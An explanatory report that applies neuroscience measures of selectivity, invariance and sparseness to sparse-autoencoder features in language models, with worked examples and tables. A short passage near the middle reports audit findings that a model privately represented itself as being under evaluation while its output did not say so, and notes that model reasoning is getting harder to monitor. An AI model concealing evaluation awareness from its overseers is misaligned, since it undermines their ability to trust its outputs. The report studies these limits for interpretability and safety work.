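# Neuroscience tests of selectivity and invariance applied to features in language models

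## What selectivity and invariance mean for a neuron and for a language-model feature

Neuroscientists use selectivity and invariance to describe what a brain cell responds to. Selectivity is the degree to which the cell responds to some inputs and not to others. Invariance is the degree to which its response to a thing stays the same when presentation details such as size, angle or lighting change. Researchers who study the inside of language models now face a similar problem. They pick out directions in a model's internal activity, call them features, and label each one with a concept, such as "Arabic script". The label then has to be checked. Because the same questions apply to brain cells, artificial neurons and features, this report uses "unit" for any single thing whose response we measure.

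Suppose a unit is labeled "bicycle". Testing it requires a stimulus set, which is the set of inputs the experimenter gives the unit. The set might contain forty photographs of bicycles from different sides and distances, a few line drawings of bicycles, and several hundred pictures of other things. If the unit responds to the bicycles but not to the other pictures, it is selective. If it responds about as strongly to a drawing or a view from above as to the ordinary side view, it is invariant to those changes.

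Selectivity and invariance are of little use without each other. A unit that is always on is perfectly invariant, because no change to the bicycle alters its response, but it carries no information about bicycles. If a unit responds to only one photograph, it is perfectly selective but fails when the same bicycle is photographed from a slightly different position. Calling something a bicycle unit means claiming that it has both properties, and that they hold beyond the images in the test. A test with only bicycles and cats can't establish this, because a unit that responds to wheels would also pass.

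### What a physiologist records

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and physiologists usually measure its response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The rate varies even when the stimulus does not, so they present each stimulus many times and take the average. The simulations in *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* used 100 one-second trials for each stimulus value. Plotting the average rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar on a screen, gives the neuron's tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, call tuning curves the standard tool for describing sensory neurons.

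The tuning curve f(θ) is the average rate at stimulus value θ. The rates r on individual trials vary around that average with distribution p(r|θ), whose width is the cell's variability. For the orientation-tuned cells of visual cortex that Butts and Goldman analysed, the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A cell that averages 4 spikes per presentation thus has a standard deviation of 2, half the mean, while a cell that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of the mean. Some of this variability is noise inside the cell, and some comes from aspects of the stimulus that θ leaves out. Some also comes from the animal, because tuning shifts with movement and brain state, according to work reviewed in *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability*.

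Physiologists often name a cell after the stimulus at the peak of its tuning curve. Butts and Goldman computed how much the responses of a cell with a typical bell-shaped curve reveal about each stimulus. With little noise, the cell best encoded stimuli 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in the firing rate. With four times as much noise, it best encoded the stimulus at the peak. Interpretability researchers commonly label a feature in a similar way, from the passages that activate it most strongly. These labels may also be a poor guide, because the inputs that a feature encodes best may not be the ones that activate it most.

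### Tokens, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn takes this list as input and adds to it. Artificial neurons do much of the computation within a layer. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which is the counterpart of a firing rate. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

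Artificial neurons can be hard to study one at a time, as a physiologist studies cells, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

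Bricken and colleagues suspected superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can fit at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular.

In a toy example, two neurons can represent three concepts if Arabic text produces the activity (1, 0), recipes produce (0, 1) and chess produces (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron then responds to two unrelated concepts. But a recipe in Arabic produces (1, 1), which points in the same direction as chess. The scheme therefore works only when the concepts are sparse, so that two of them rarely occur together.

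Mixed neurons can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues themselves showed. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

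### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions and not along single neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Write x for the activity at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

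fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and aᵢ a learned offset. The function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature can be exactly off. The second half, the decoder, adds up the active features to rebuild the activity:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

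‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the network to use few features at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, reducing the penalty to almost zero without changing the reconstruction.

This loss contains no concepts. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is active and proposing a description. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

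Since October 2026, researchers have again been debating whether models need this untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of one neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable.

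In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. This result is better evidence about how many neurons one has to read than about whether each has a single meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. If that is right, there is still a reason to use a dictionary on the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues used one.

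A selectivity measure based only on what activates a unit can miss what those activations have in common, and most of the measures physiologists use are of this kind. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks mixed, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

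### Counting hits and false alarms

For a concept that is either present or absent, four counts are enough to describe a unit. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The table applies those two figures to a million tokens and assumes, for illustration, that the feature is active on 70% of the Arabic tokens.

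| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 910 | 390 | 1,300 |
| Other text | 213 | 998,487 | 998,700 |
| Total | 1,123 | 998,877 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the unit's activations on which the concept is present, here 910 of 1,123, or 81%. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit is active, 910 of 1,300, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the concept that activate the unit, 213 of 998,700, or 0.02%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that contain the concept, 0.13%. Of the two useless units in the bicycle example, the one that is always on has perfect recall but a precision equal to the base rate, and the one that fires on a single photograph has perfect precision but almost no recall.

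A unit's precision depends heavily on how common Arabic is in the test text. If recall stays at 70% but the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, which still sounds low, the unit fires on 9,987 non-Arabic tokens in the million above, and its precision drops to about 8%. On a test set that is half Arabic, which an experimenter might well use, the same unit with the same recall and false-alarm rate has a precision of nearly 99%.

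All four counts also depend on how one defines "active". In Bricken and colleagues' data, the share of Arabic was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. To test invariance, one has to compute recall separately for each kind of presentation (for example, Arabic, Farsi and Urdu) and compare the results, because a single recall figure averages over every way the concept occurs.

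The vocabulary can mislead anyone who reads both literatures, because the same words have different meanings. In Anthropic's papers, "specificity" means precision, so the feature in the table has a specificity of 81%. In medical statistics, it means the share of inputs *without* the concept that leave the unit silent, which is 99.98% for the same feature. Bricken and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean recall. For Butts and Goldman, a cell is sensitive where its tuning curve is steep and insensitive at the peak, where its response is strongest. In the simulation study of spiking networks, an average steepness of this sort is called both "selectivity index" and "sensitivity index". "Precision" and "recall" are safer terms because they don't have competing meanings.

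### What changes between a brain and a model

Interpretability researchers have an easier job than physiologists in most respects, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Chris Olah, 2021) lists the advantages. A physiologist records from a limited number of cells, has limited control over which ones, and loses them when the probe comes out. An interpretability researcher can read every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs and knows the strength of every connection. Anyone with a copy of the model can return to the same neuron years later.

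There is no recording noise either. The same text gives the same activation each time, so repeated trials are unnecessary. But a feature's activation can still differ between two passages that both contain Arabic script, because the passages differ in many other ways. The spread around a feature's tuning curve comes entirely from what the experimenter left out of θ. Measuring this spread requires more varied inputs, and repeating the same ones won't reduce it.

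Interventions on a language model are also exact. Neuroscientists can temporarily silence cells with light, a technique called optogenetics. Bricken and colleagues ran their model up to the feature's layer, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution and let the computation continue. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The autoencoder never sees the model's output during training, which makes this stronger evidence that the model uses the feature. If the feature merely reflected some pattern in the text, there would be no reason to expect it to affect the predictions in the right way.

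One disadvantage of studying features is that they depend on the tool fitted to find them, whereas a brain cell exists whether or not anyone records from it. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the sparsity penalty λ, and different choices give different features. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did find a close match for the Arabic feature in a second model they had trained from a different random start, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of activations. That is good evidence that the feature was not an accident of one training run, though both models learned from the same data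 and both dictionaries came from the same method.

Neuroscience's own methods are not a settled standard either. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) pointed out that there is little empirical evidence that the field's common analysis tools find what they are meant to, and proposed trying them on artificial networks, where researchers can check the answer.

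### Why the checking matters now

Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a new variant in June in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). But ambitions for them have changed. In December, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift is that reading what a model writes may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

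A wrong label now has practical consequences that it did not have in 2023, because Anthropic runs production monitors that build on tools for translating internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a model describes an activation in words, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Training does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model represented itself as being under evaluation but its output did not mention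 this, and they checked those findings with independent methods.

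## Lifetime sparseness, from visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

Lifetime sparseness measures how unevenly a unit's responses are distributed across a stimulus set, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cell that responds equally to every picture scores 0, and a cell that responds to only one picture scores 1. Unlike precision and recall, it doesn't require a named concept or a rule for when the unit counts as active. This is useful to physiologists, who often want to score a cell before they know what it responds to. Not needing a label also makes the measure easy to apply to language models, but it limits what we can learn about a label from a score.

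### The formula

The measure goes back to the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. If r is the unit's average response to each of n stimuli, their ratio is

a = (mean r)² / mean(r²)

Both halves average the same responses, but the lower half squares them first, which gives large responses extra weight. When all the responses are equal, the two halves are equal too, and a is 1. When only one stimulus evokes a response, a falls to 1/n, its lowest possible value. William Vinje and Jack Gallant turned the ratio into a score that rises with selectivity:

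S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

Subtracting a from 1 makes higher values mean greater selectivity. Dividing by 1 − 1/n, the largest value 1 − a can take, makes the maximum score 1. Without the division, a perfectly selective cell would score only 0.8 on a set of five stimuli. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) omits the division, but this makes almost no difference with the 1,000 image fragments it uses.

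It is safest to check the formula a paper uses, because some papers report *a* itself as "sparseness", so that 1 means unselective, and verbal descriptions of the score can be backwards. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies the flipped formula to artificial units and describes lifetime sparseness as the proportion of stimuli for which a unit is active, although the score falls as that proportion rises.

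Suppose five pictures evoke 10, 5, 1, 0 and 0 spikes per second. The mean is 3.2, and its square is 10.24. The mean of the squares is (100 + 25 + 1)/5, or 25.2. So a is 0.41, and S is 0.59/0.8, or 0.74. The table shows three changes to this example. Its last column gives n × a, the number of stimuli that would produce the same score if the unit responded equally to them and not at all to the rest.

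| Responses | S | Equivalent number of stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.74 | 2.0 of 5 |
| The same, plus fifteen stimuli that evoke nothing | 0.95 | 2.0 of 20 |
| The original five, each raised by a baseline of 5 | 0.23 | 4.1 of 5 |
| The original five, each squared | 0.88 | 1.5 of 5 |

The second row uses the same cell and only adds pictures that the cell doesn't respond to. A score therefore means little without its stimulus set. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* found higher lifetime sparseness in V1, the primary visual cortex, than the averages of 0.49 and 0.41 that an earlier study had found in two monkeys, and it attributes part of the difference to its larger stimuli. Its cells also scored higher during active viewing than when an image simply flashed up.

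The baseline in the third row does not change the differences between the responses, so the five pictures can be distinguished from the cell's responses as well as before if its noise has not changed. But S drops. Since mean(r²) equals (mean r)² plus the variance, a equals 1/(1 + (standard deviation/mean)²), and a baseline raises the mean without changing the standard deviation. Multiplying every response by the same factor scales both equally and leaves S unchanged, so scores can be compared between responses measured on different scales, such as spikes per second and feature activations.

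The formula requires responses that are never negative. A unit that gives 1 to one stimulus and −1 to another has a mean of zero and a meaningless score of 2. Wienisch and Murthy (2016), in *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, chose a measure of this type for that reason when they recorded cells in the olfactory bulb of mice. They also valued that lifetime sparseness needs no threshold for what counts as a response, since many of their weaker responses were hard to tell from noise. Features from a sparse autoencoder meet the requirement because ReLU removes negative values. Many artificial neurons don't, so one would have to score their positive and negative responses separately.

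### Lifetime and population sparseness

In a table of responses with one row per unit and one column per stimulus, lifetime sparseness applies the formula to a row. Population sparseness applies it to a column, and so measures how unevenly a single stimulus activates the units. If four units all respond equally to the same stimulus and only to that stimulus, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that stimulus is 0. If one unit responds equally to every stimulus and the other three are silent, population sparseness is 1 for every stimulus, but the active unit's lifetime sparseness is 0.

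If units are either on or off, average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness roughly agree, because the share of filled entries in a table of units by stimuli is the same whether one counts by rows or by columns. Population sparseness is harder to measure in a brain because it requires recording many neurons' responses to the same stimuli. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* measured it with about 1,000 neurons in each of two awake macaques and 2,250 natural images.

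With graded responses, lifetime and population sparseness can differ. Lifetime sparseness ignores the overall scale of a row, but population sparseness does not, so a few units with very large responses can make every column look sparse without changing the lifetime sparseness of any row. Willmore and colleagues note that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. They simulated 256 model neurons that learned from natural images by a rule that changed each neuron without regard to the others. Each neuron responded sparsely, but most ended up detecting the same vertical stripes, so together they represented a few features many times over and missed much of the rest of the image. When Willmore and colleagues divided each neuron's response by a measure of the whole group's activity, as real visual cortex appears to do, the neurons learned a much wider range of orientations.

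A sparse population doesn't imply selective units either. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats with a glass electrode that attaches to a single cell, a method that can find cells even when they are silent. At any instant, a sound typically drove less than 5% of the neurons above 20 spikes per second. Half of the neurons they tested with tones showed no change in firing. Hromádka and colleagues point out that each of these neurons might still fire strongly for a sound that wasn't played. Because they played the same sounds to every cell, they could measure how sparse the population's response was, but the selectivity of the unresponsive cells remains unknown.

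Lifetime sparseness is the relevant measure for a label on one feature. People easily confuse it with population sparseness, because researchers usually describe a sparse autoencoder by the number of features active per token, which is counted down a column of the table.

### How the recording method changes the score

An electrode detects the spikes of nearby cells directly. Two-photon calcium imaging films a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell spikes. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared the two methods in mouse visual cortex, using 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice and 11,030 electrode-recorded neurons from 52 mice. The cells were different but came from the same five visual areas, and both samples contained only cells that were probably excitatory. The mice were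 awake and saw the same stimuli on closely matched equipment.

The main test used striped patterns that drifted in eight directions at five rates, with each of the 40 combinations presented 15 times. For the electrode data, a response was the number of spikes during the two-second presentation. For the imaging data, it was the total size of the events, which are sudden rises in brightness that an algorithm detected.

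The two methods agreed well on which patterns the cells preferred but disagreed on selectivity, with imaging giving higher lifetime sparseness in every area. Siegle and colleagues measured the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and got an average of 0.41. They found that differences in cortical layer, how much the mice ran and the presence of the glowing protein could not explain the disagreement.

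Most of the gap arose because calcium signals exaggerate bursts. In an electrode recording, four spikes count the same whether they come in quick succession or are spread over two seconds. In imaging, the burst can look ten times larger than the spread-out spikes, and isolated spikes may disappear into the noise. The last row of the table above shows a simple version of this effect, where squaring the responses raises S from 0.74 to 0.88. Siegle and colleagues tested this explanation by converting their electrode recordings into simulated calcium signals and running the same event-finding algorithm on them. Nearly every neuron became more selective, and the distance fell to 0.14. Two random samples of the imaging data differed by only about 0.06, so they could not explain the whole gap.

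The choice of algorithm also mattered. Siegle and colleagues compared their usual algorithm, which has a built-in penalty that favours few events, with one that has no such penalty. On cells whose true spikes were known from simultaneous electrode recordings, the two predicted the firing rate about equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.50. But the algorithm without the penalty had a false-positive rate of 21%, compared with 8% for the usual one. False events are always positive, so over many presentations they add up to a baseline like the one in the table's third row. In one example neuron, a related index of orientation selectivity was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.45 without it. Across the imaged population, removing the penalty lowered selectivity to below even the electrode values.

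Electrode recordings also have errors, because spikes from neighbouring cells can end up in a neuron's record and make it look less selective. Siegle and colleagues therefore treat neither method as the standard. They advise researchers to test how much a conclusion changes under different processing choices, and found that conclusions about selectivity changed a great deal.

### From sparse to non-sparse neurons in macaques

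In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt that a low score means a cell is not selective for anything. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area that responds to more complex shapes and textures, using two macaques for each area. In each session, they showed the monkey between 7,500 and 15,000 different images. They then trained a "digital twin" for each neuron, a deep network that predicts the neuron's response to a new image. They kept only the neurons whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded response, which left 443 in V1 but only 205 in V4. They used these models to estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million images, far more than they could show a monkey.

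Their measure of lifetime sparseness was skewness, which describes how far a distribution stretches to one side. A neuron with a few very strong responses and many weak ones has a high skewness. Unlike S, skewness has no upper limit of 1, and adding a baseline does not affect it. The five responses in the worked example have a skewness of 0.84 with or without the extra 5 spikes per second. Other studies, such as *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, use kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Sparseness values from studies that use different measures are not comparable.

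Neurons in both areas formed a continuum from non-sparse to sparse. Karantzas and colleagues classed neurons as non-sparse if their skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. Skewness from the models correlated moderately with skewness from the recorded responses to test images (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4). Neurons that fired more while the monkey looked at a blank grey screen tended to be less sparse. A constant baseline does not affect skewness, so this is not the arithmetic effect that a higher baseline would have on S. A neuron that is nearly silent at rest can only increase its firing, whereas one with a high resting rate can also decrease it.

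Many non-sparse neurons fired above their resting rate for one kind of image and below it for another. Karantzas and colleagues collected the ten images that activated each neuron most and the ten that activated it least, then measured the similarity within each set using a separate model trained on human judgements of similarity. The images in each set were more alike than randomly chosen images. In V4, similarity to the single most and single least activating images explained on average 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse neurons, compared with 4% for random images.

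In the published reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity*, one reviewer asked whether 2 was a good threshold, and another thought that losing half the V4 neurons cast doubt on the V4 results. Karantzas and colleagues replied that they chose the threshold for convenience and that their findings do not depend on its exact value. For V4, they cited the complexity of the cells and image context that the models lacked. The V4 result thus applies to the neurons that the models could predict, and the others may behave differently. It also rests mostly on predicted responses, but in the recordings, the test images that the models ranked lowest pushed non-sparse neurons below their baseline, which supports the main claim.

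### What the score measures in a sparse autoencoder

For a language-model feature, each token can serve as one stimulus, and the counterpart of lifetime sparseness is feature density, the share p of tokens on which the feature is active. If the feature's activation is always 1 or 0, mean r and mean(r²) both equal p, so a is p²/p = p. With a large number of tokens, S is therefore about 1 − p. If the activations vary in strength, a is smaller than p and S is higher, so 1 − p is the lowest score the feature can have.

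In the illustrative table for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues, the feature was active on 1,123 of a million tokens, which gives a lifetime sparseness score of at least 0.9989. Scattering the same activations at random over the text would not change the score, because the formula does not depend on which tokens they fall on. A feature that responds to twenty unrelated concepts, each present on 0.005% of tokens, has a density of 0.1% and a score of 0.999, but its precision for any one of those concepts is only 5%. A feature that is active on every comma and nothing else would score about 0.96 in a text where 4% of the tokens are commas. Lifetime sparseness therefore ranks the mixture above the feature with a single clear meaning. Indices based on labelled classes do depend on which inputs activate a unit, though they can disagree with one another.

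High scores are also partly a result of training, which penalizes activity, and they don't depend on whether the features' labels are correct. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, so the densities of all features add up to the average number of active features per token. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, that number was below 300. For the smallest dictionary, which has about 1 million features, this gives an average density below 0.03% and an average score above 0.9997 for features that are active at all.

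The encoder can raise the sparseness score S without any change in the model. Suppose a direction in the model's activity has readings of 15, 10, 6, 5 and 5 on five tokens, which gives an S of 0.23. An encoder with an offset of −5 turns them into 10, 5, 1, 0 and 0, and S rises to 0.74. A larger offset would also reduce the third reading to zero. This is much like the effect Siegle and colleagues found in event detection, where a penalty in the analysis software made the same neurons look more selective. Comparing features with a model's own neurons is therefore unfair if only the features have passed through a step that removes weak activity.

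A high lifetime sparseness score does not show that a unit has learned anything. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, simulated a network that learns to represent natural images with little activity, to explain why activity in the visual cortex of young ferrets becomes less sparse as the animals mature. When the network started with random weights, high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, its lifetime and population sparseness both fell as it learned receptive fields like those in V1. When it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, both rose. The final networks were very similar. In the first case, the network scored higher before training, when its random weights represented nothing useful, than it did afterward.

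Population measures need a comparison too. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested several on artificial data for which they knew the true number of active features. Counting the features with non-zero activations overestimated this number. Dividing the total activation by the largest activation, which gives weak features less weight, produced a close estimate when the result was below about 20. Deng and colleagues then applied a related measure to the token embeddings (the vectors with which a model first represents each token) of models such as BERT and GPT-2. The embeddings were much sparser than random data with a bell-shaped distribution. This comparison is better evidence of sparse structure than the score alone, because the method also produced a decomposition of the random data. However, it concerns the model's activity as a whole and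 cannot confirm the label of a single feature.

The choice of stimuli matters as much as it does in visual cortex. A feature that is active only on the first token of every 1,000-token passage scores 0.999 when scored by token, but 0 when scored by its average activation in each passage, because that average is the same for every passage. Zylberberg and DeWeese similarly point out that the lifetime sparseness of neurons varies with the time scale of the measurement. The mix of texts also affects the score. On a test set that is half Arabic, the Arabic feature with 70% recall is active on 35% of tokens, and its lowest possible score drops from 0.9989 to 0.65.

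### What lifetime sparseness can still show

For a fixed set of tokens and a fixed encoder, the difference between S and 1 − p shows how much of a feature's activity is weak. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1,000 tokens out of a million and 0.1 on another 100,000. Its density is 10.1%, so 1 − p is 0.90, but S is 0.996, equivalent to equal activity on about 4,000 tokens. With a gap this large, a label based on the strongest passages may describe only a hundredth of the tokens on which the feature is active. Density alone would not reveal this, because it counts activations of 0.1 and 10 equally.

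A feature with an unusually low sparseness score is active on a large share of tokens. The training penalty applies to every activation, so such a feature must reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset it. The feature may represent something common, such as punctuation, or a quantity that is present to some degree in most text. These features are worth examining before dismissing them, since many non-sparse neurons in the macaque results turned out to have structured responses. One difference is that a feature's activation cannot go below zero, so if a direction in the model's activity has a meaning at both ends, each end needs its own feature.

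Density can also prove some labels wrong without anyone reading a passage. If a concept has base rate b and a feature has density p, the two can occur together on at most the smaller of those shares of tokens. Recall therefore cannot exceed p/b, and precision cannot exceed b/p. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. A feature active on 1% of those tokens can have a precision of at most 13% for Arabic, and one active on 0.01% can have a recall of at most 8%. A feature with a density close to 0.13% would pass this test but could still be active on the wrong tokens.

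## A "Monarch butterfly" unit on which selectivity indices disagree

When classes are labelled, researchers can measure selectivity with several indices other than lifetime sparseness, but these can give the same unit very different scores. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* using AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They studied 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7), where training does not assign a category to any unit.

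Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. If a unit doesn't respond to one of the butterfly photographs they kept, that can't be because the network misclassified the photograph.

### Four indices

The simplest index is precision, the largest share of the unit's 60 most activating photographs that belongs to a single class. Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, with human raters naming the objects, and called a unit an "object detector" if its precision was above 75%.

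The class-conditional mean index, or CCMAS, uses all the images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, modelled it on the selectivity indices of neuroscience and used it to ask whether selective units matter more to a network's performance. If μ_A is the unit's mean activation on class A and μ_¬A its mean on everything else, then

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

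The unit's score is the value for the class with the highest mean. It is 0 if all classes have the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the unit at all. Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

Recall at perfect precision, a much stricter index, is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image from other classes. A score of 1 means that every image in the class does so, which meets Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues' criterion for a "localist" unit. Bowers compares such units to "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for a single person or thing.

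Bowers and colleagues had found localist units, including one for the letter "j", in small networks that learned to recall lists of words, but not in networks trained on one word at a time. They argue that a network has to hold several words at once to recall a list, and that overlapping patterns would then blend into an ambiguous one, much as an Arabic recipe looked like chess in the two-neuron example.

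Maximum informedness also requires a threshold, above which the unit counts as active. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate (equivalently, recall plus specificity, in the medical sense, minus 1). A unit that is always on scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. Maximum informedness is the highest value across all classes and thresholds.

### Unit fc6.1199

No hidden unit in AlexNet met the localist criterion. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for a unit in layer fc7, and the images that activated it most were mostly of Monarch butterflies. Many units looked selective by the other indices. Of the 2,239 units tested in fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, though only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

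Gale and colleagues looked most closely at unit 1199 in layer fc6. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarch butterflies, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS was 0.92 and its maximum informedness 0.82. But the data set contained 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the unit's activations for them covered its whole range, from 0 to 95, including 72 photographs that did not activate it at all.

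The table shows what the unit detects at three thresholds. The first and third rows follow from the published counts. Gale and colleagues report the informedness at the best threshold but not the recall and specificity used to calculate it, so the middle row assumes a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which give the reported informedness.

| Threshold | Butterflies above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
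|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 98% | 4.8% | 0.0001% | 0.05 |
| Best informedness (illustrative) | 1,117 | 57,624 | 1.9% | 90% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | 123,633 | 0.9% | 94% | 17% | 0.77 |

Even a perfect butterfly detector would have a recall of 4.8% at the threshold in the first row, because its top 60 images could include at most 60 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs. Gale and colleagues cite this recall as a weakness of the unit, but it is weaker evidence against the label than it looks. The stronger evidence is that a threshold low enough to catch most of the butterflies also includes tens of thousands of other images.

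### False alarms and the base rate

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold of best informedness were false alarms. This is a share of the unit's activations, or 1 minus the precision, rather than a false-alarm rate. In one figure, they label it "False alarm proportion", which is a better name. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate can therefore be at most about 12%, because informedness is 0.82 and the 72 butterfly images that did not activate the unit limit recall to 94%.

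The same limits imply that at most about 98.7% of the activations above this threshold can be false alarms, so the published figure is slightly too high, though the difference hardly affects the argument. The published figure fits the third row of the table, where 99.1% of the images that activate the unit at all are not butterflies.

As with Arabic script, precision depends on the base rate, and the dataset has 580 other images for every Monarch. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, the unit produces 46 false alarms for every 0.9 hits, so about 98% of its activations are not for Monarchs. Activation above the threshold is still informative, because an image that reaches it is 11 times as likely to be a Monarch as an image picked at random.

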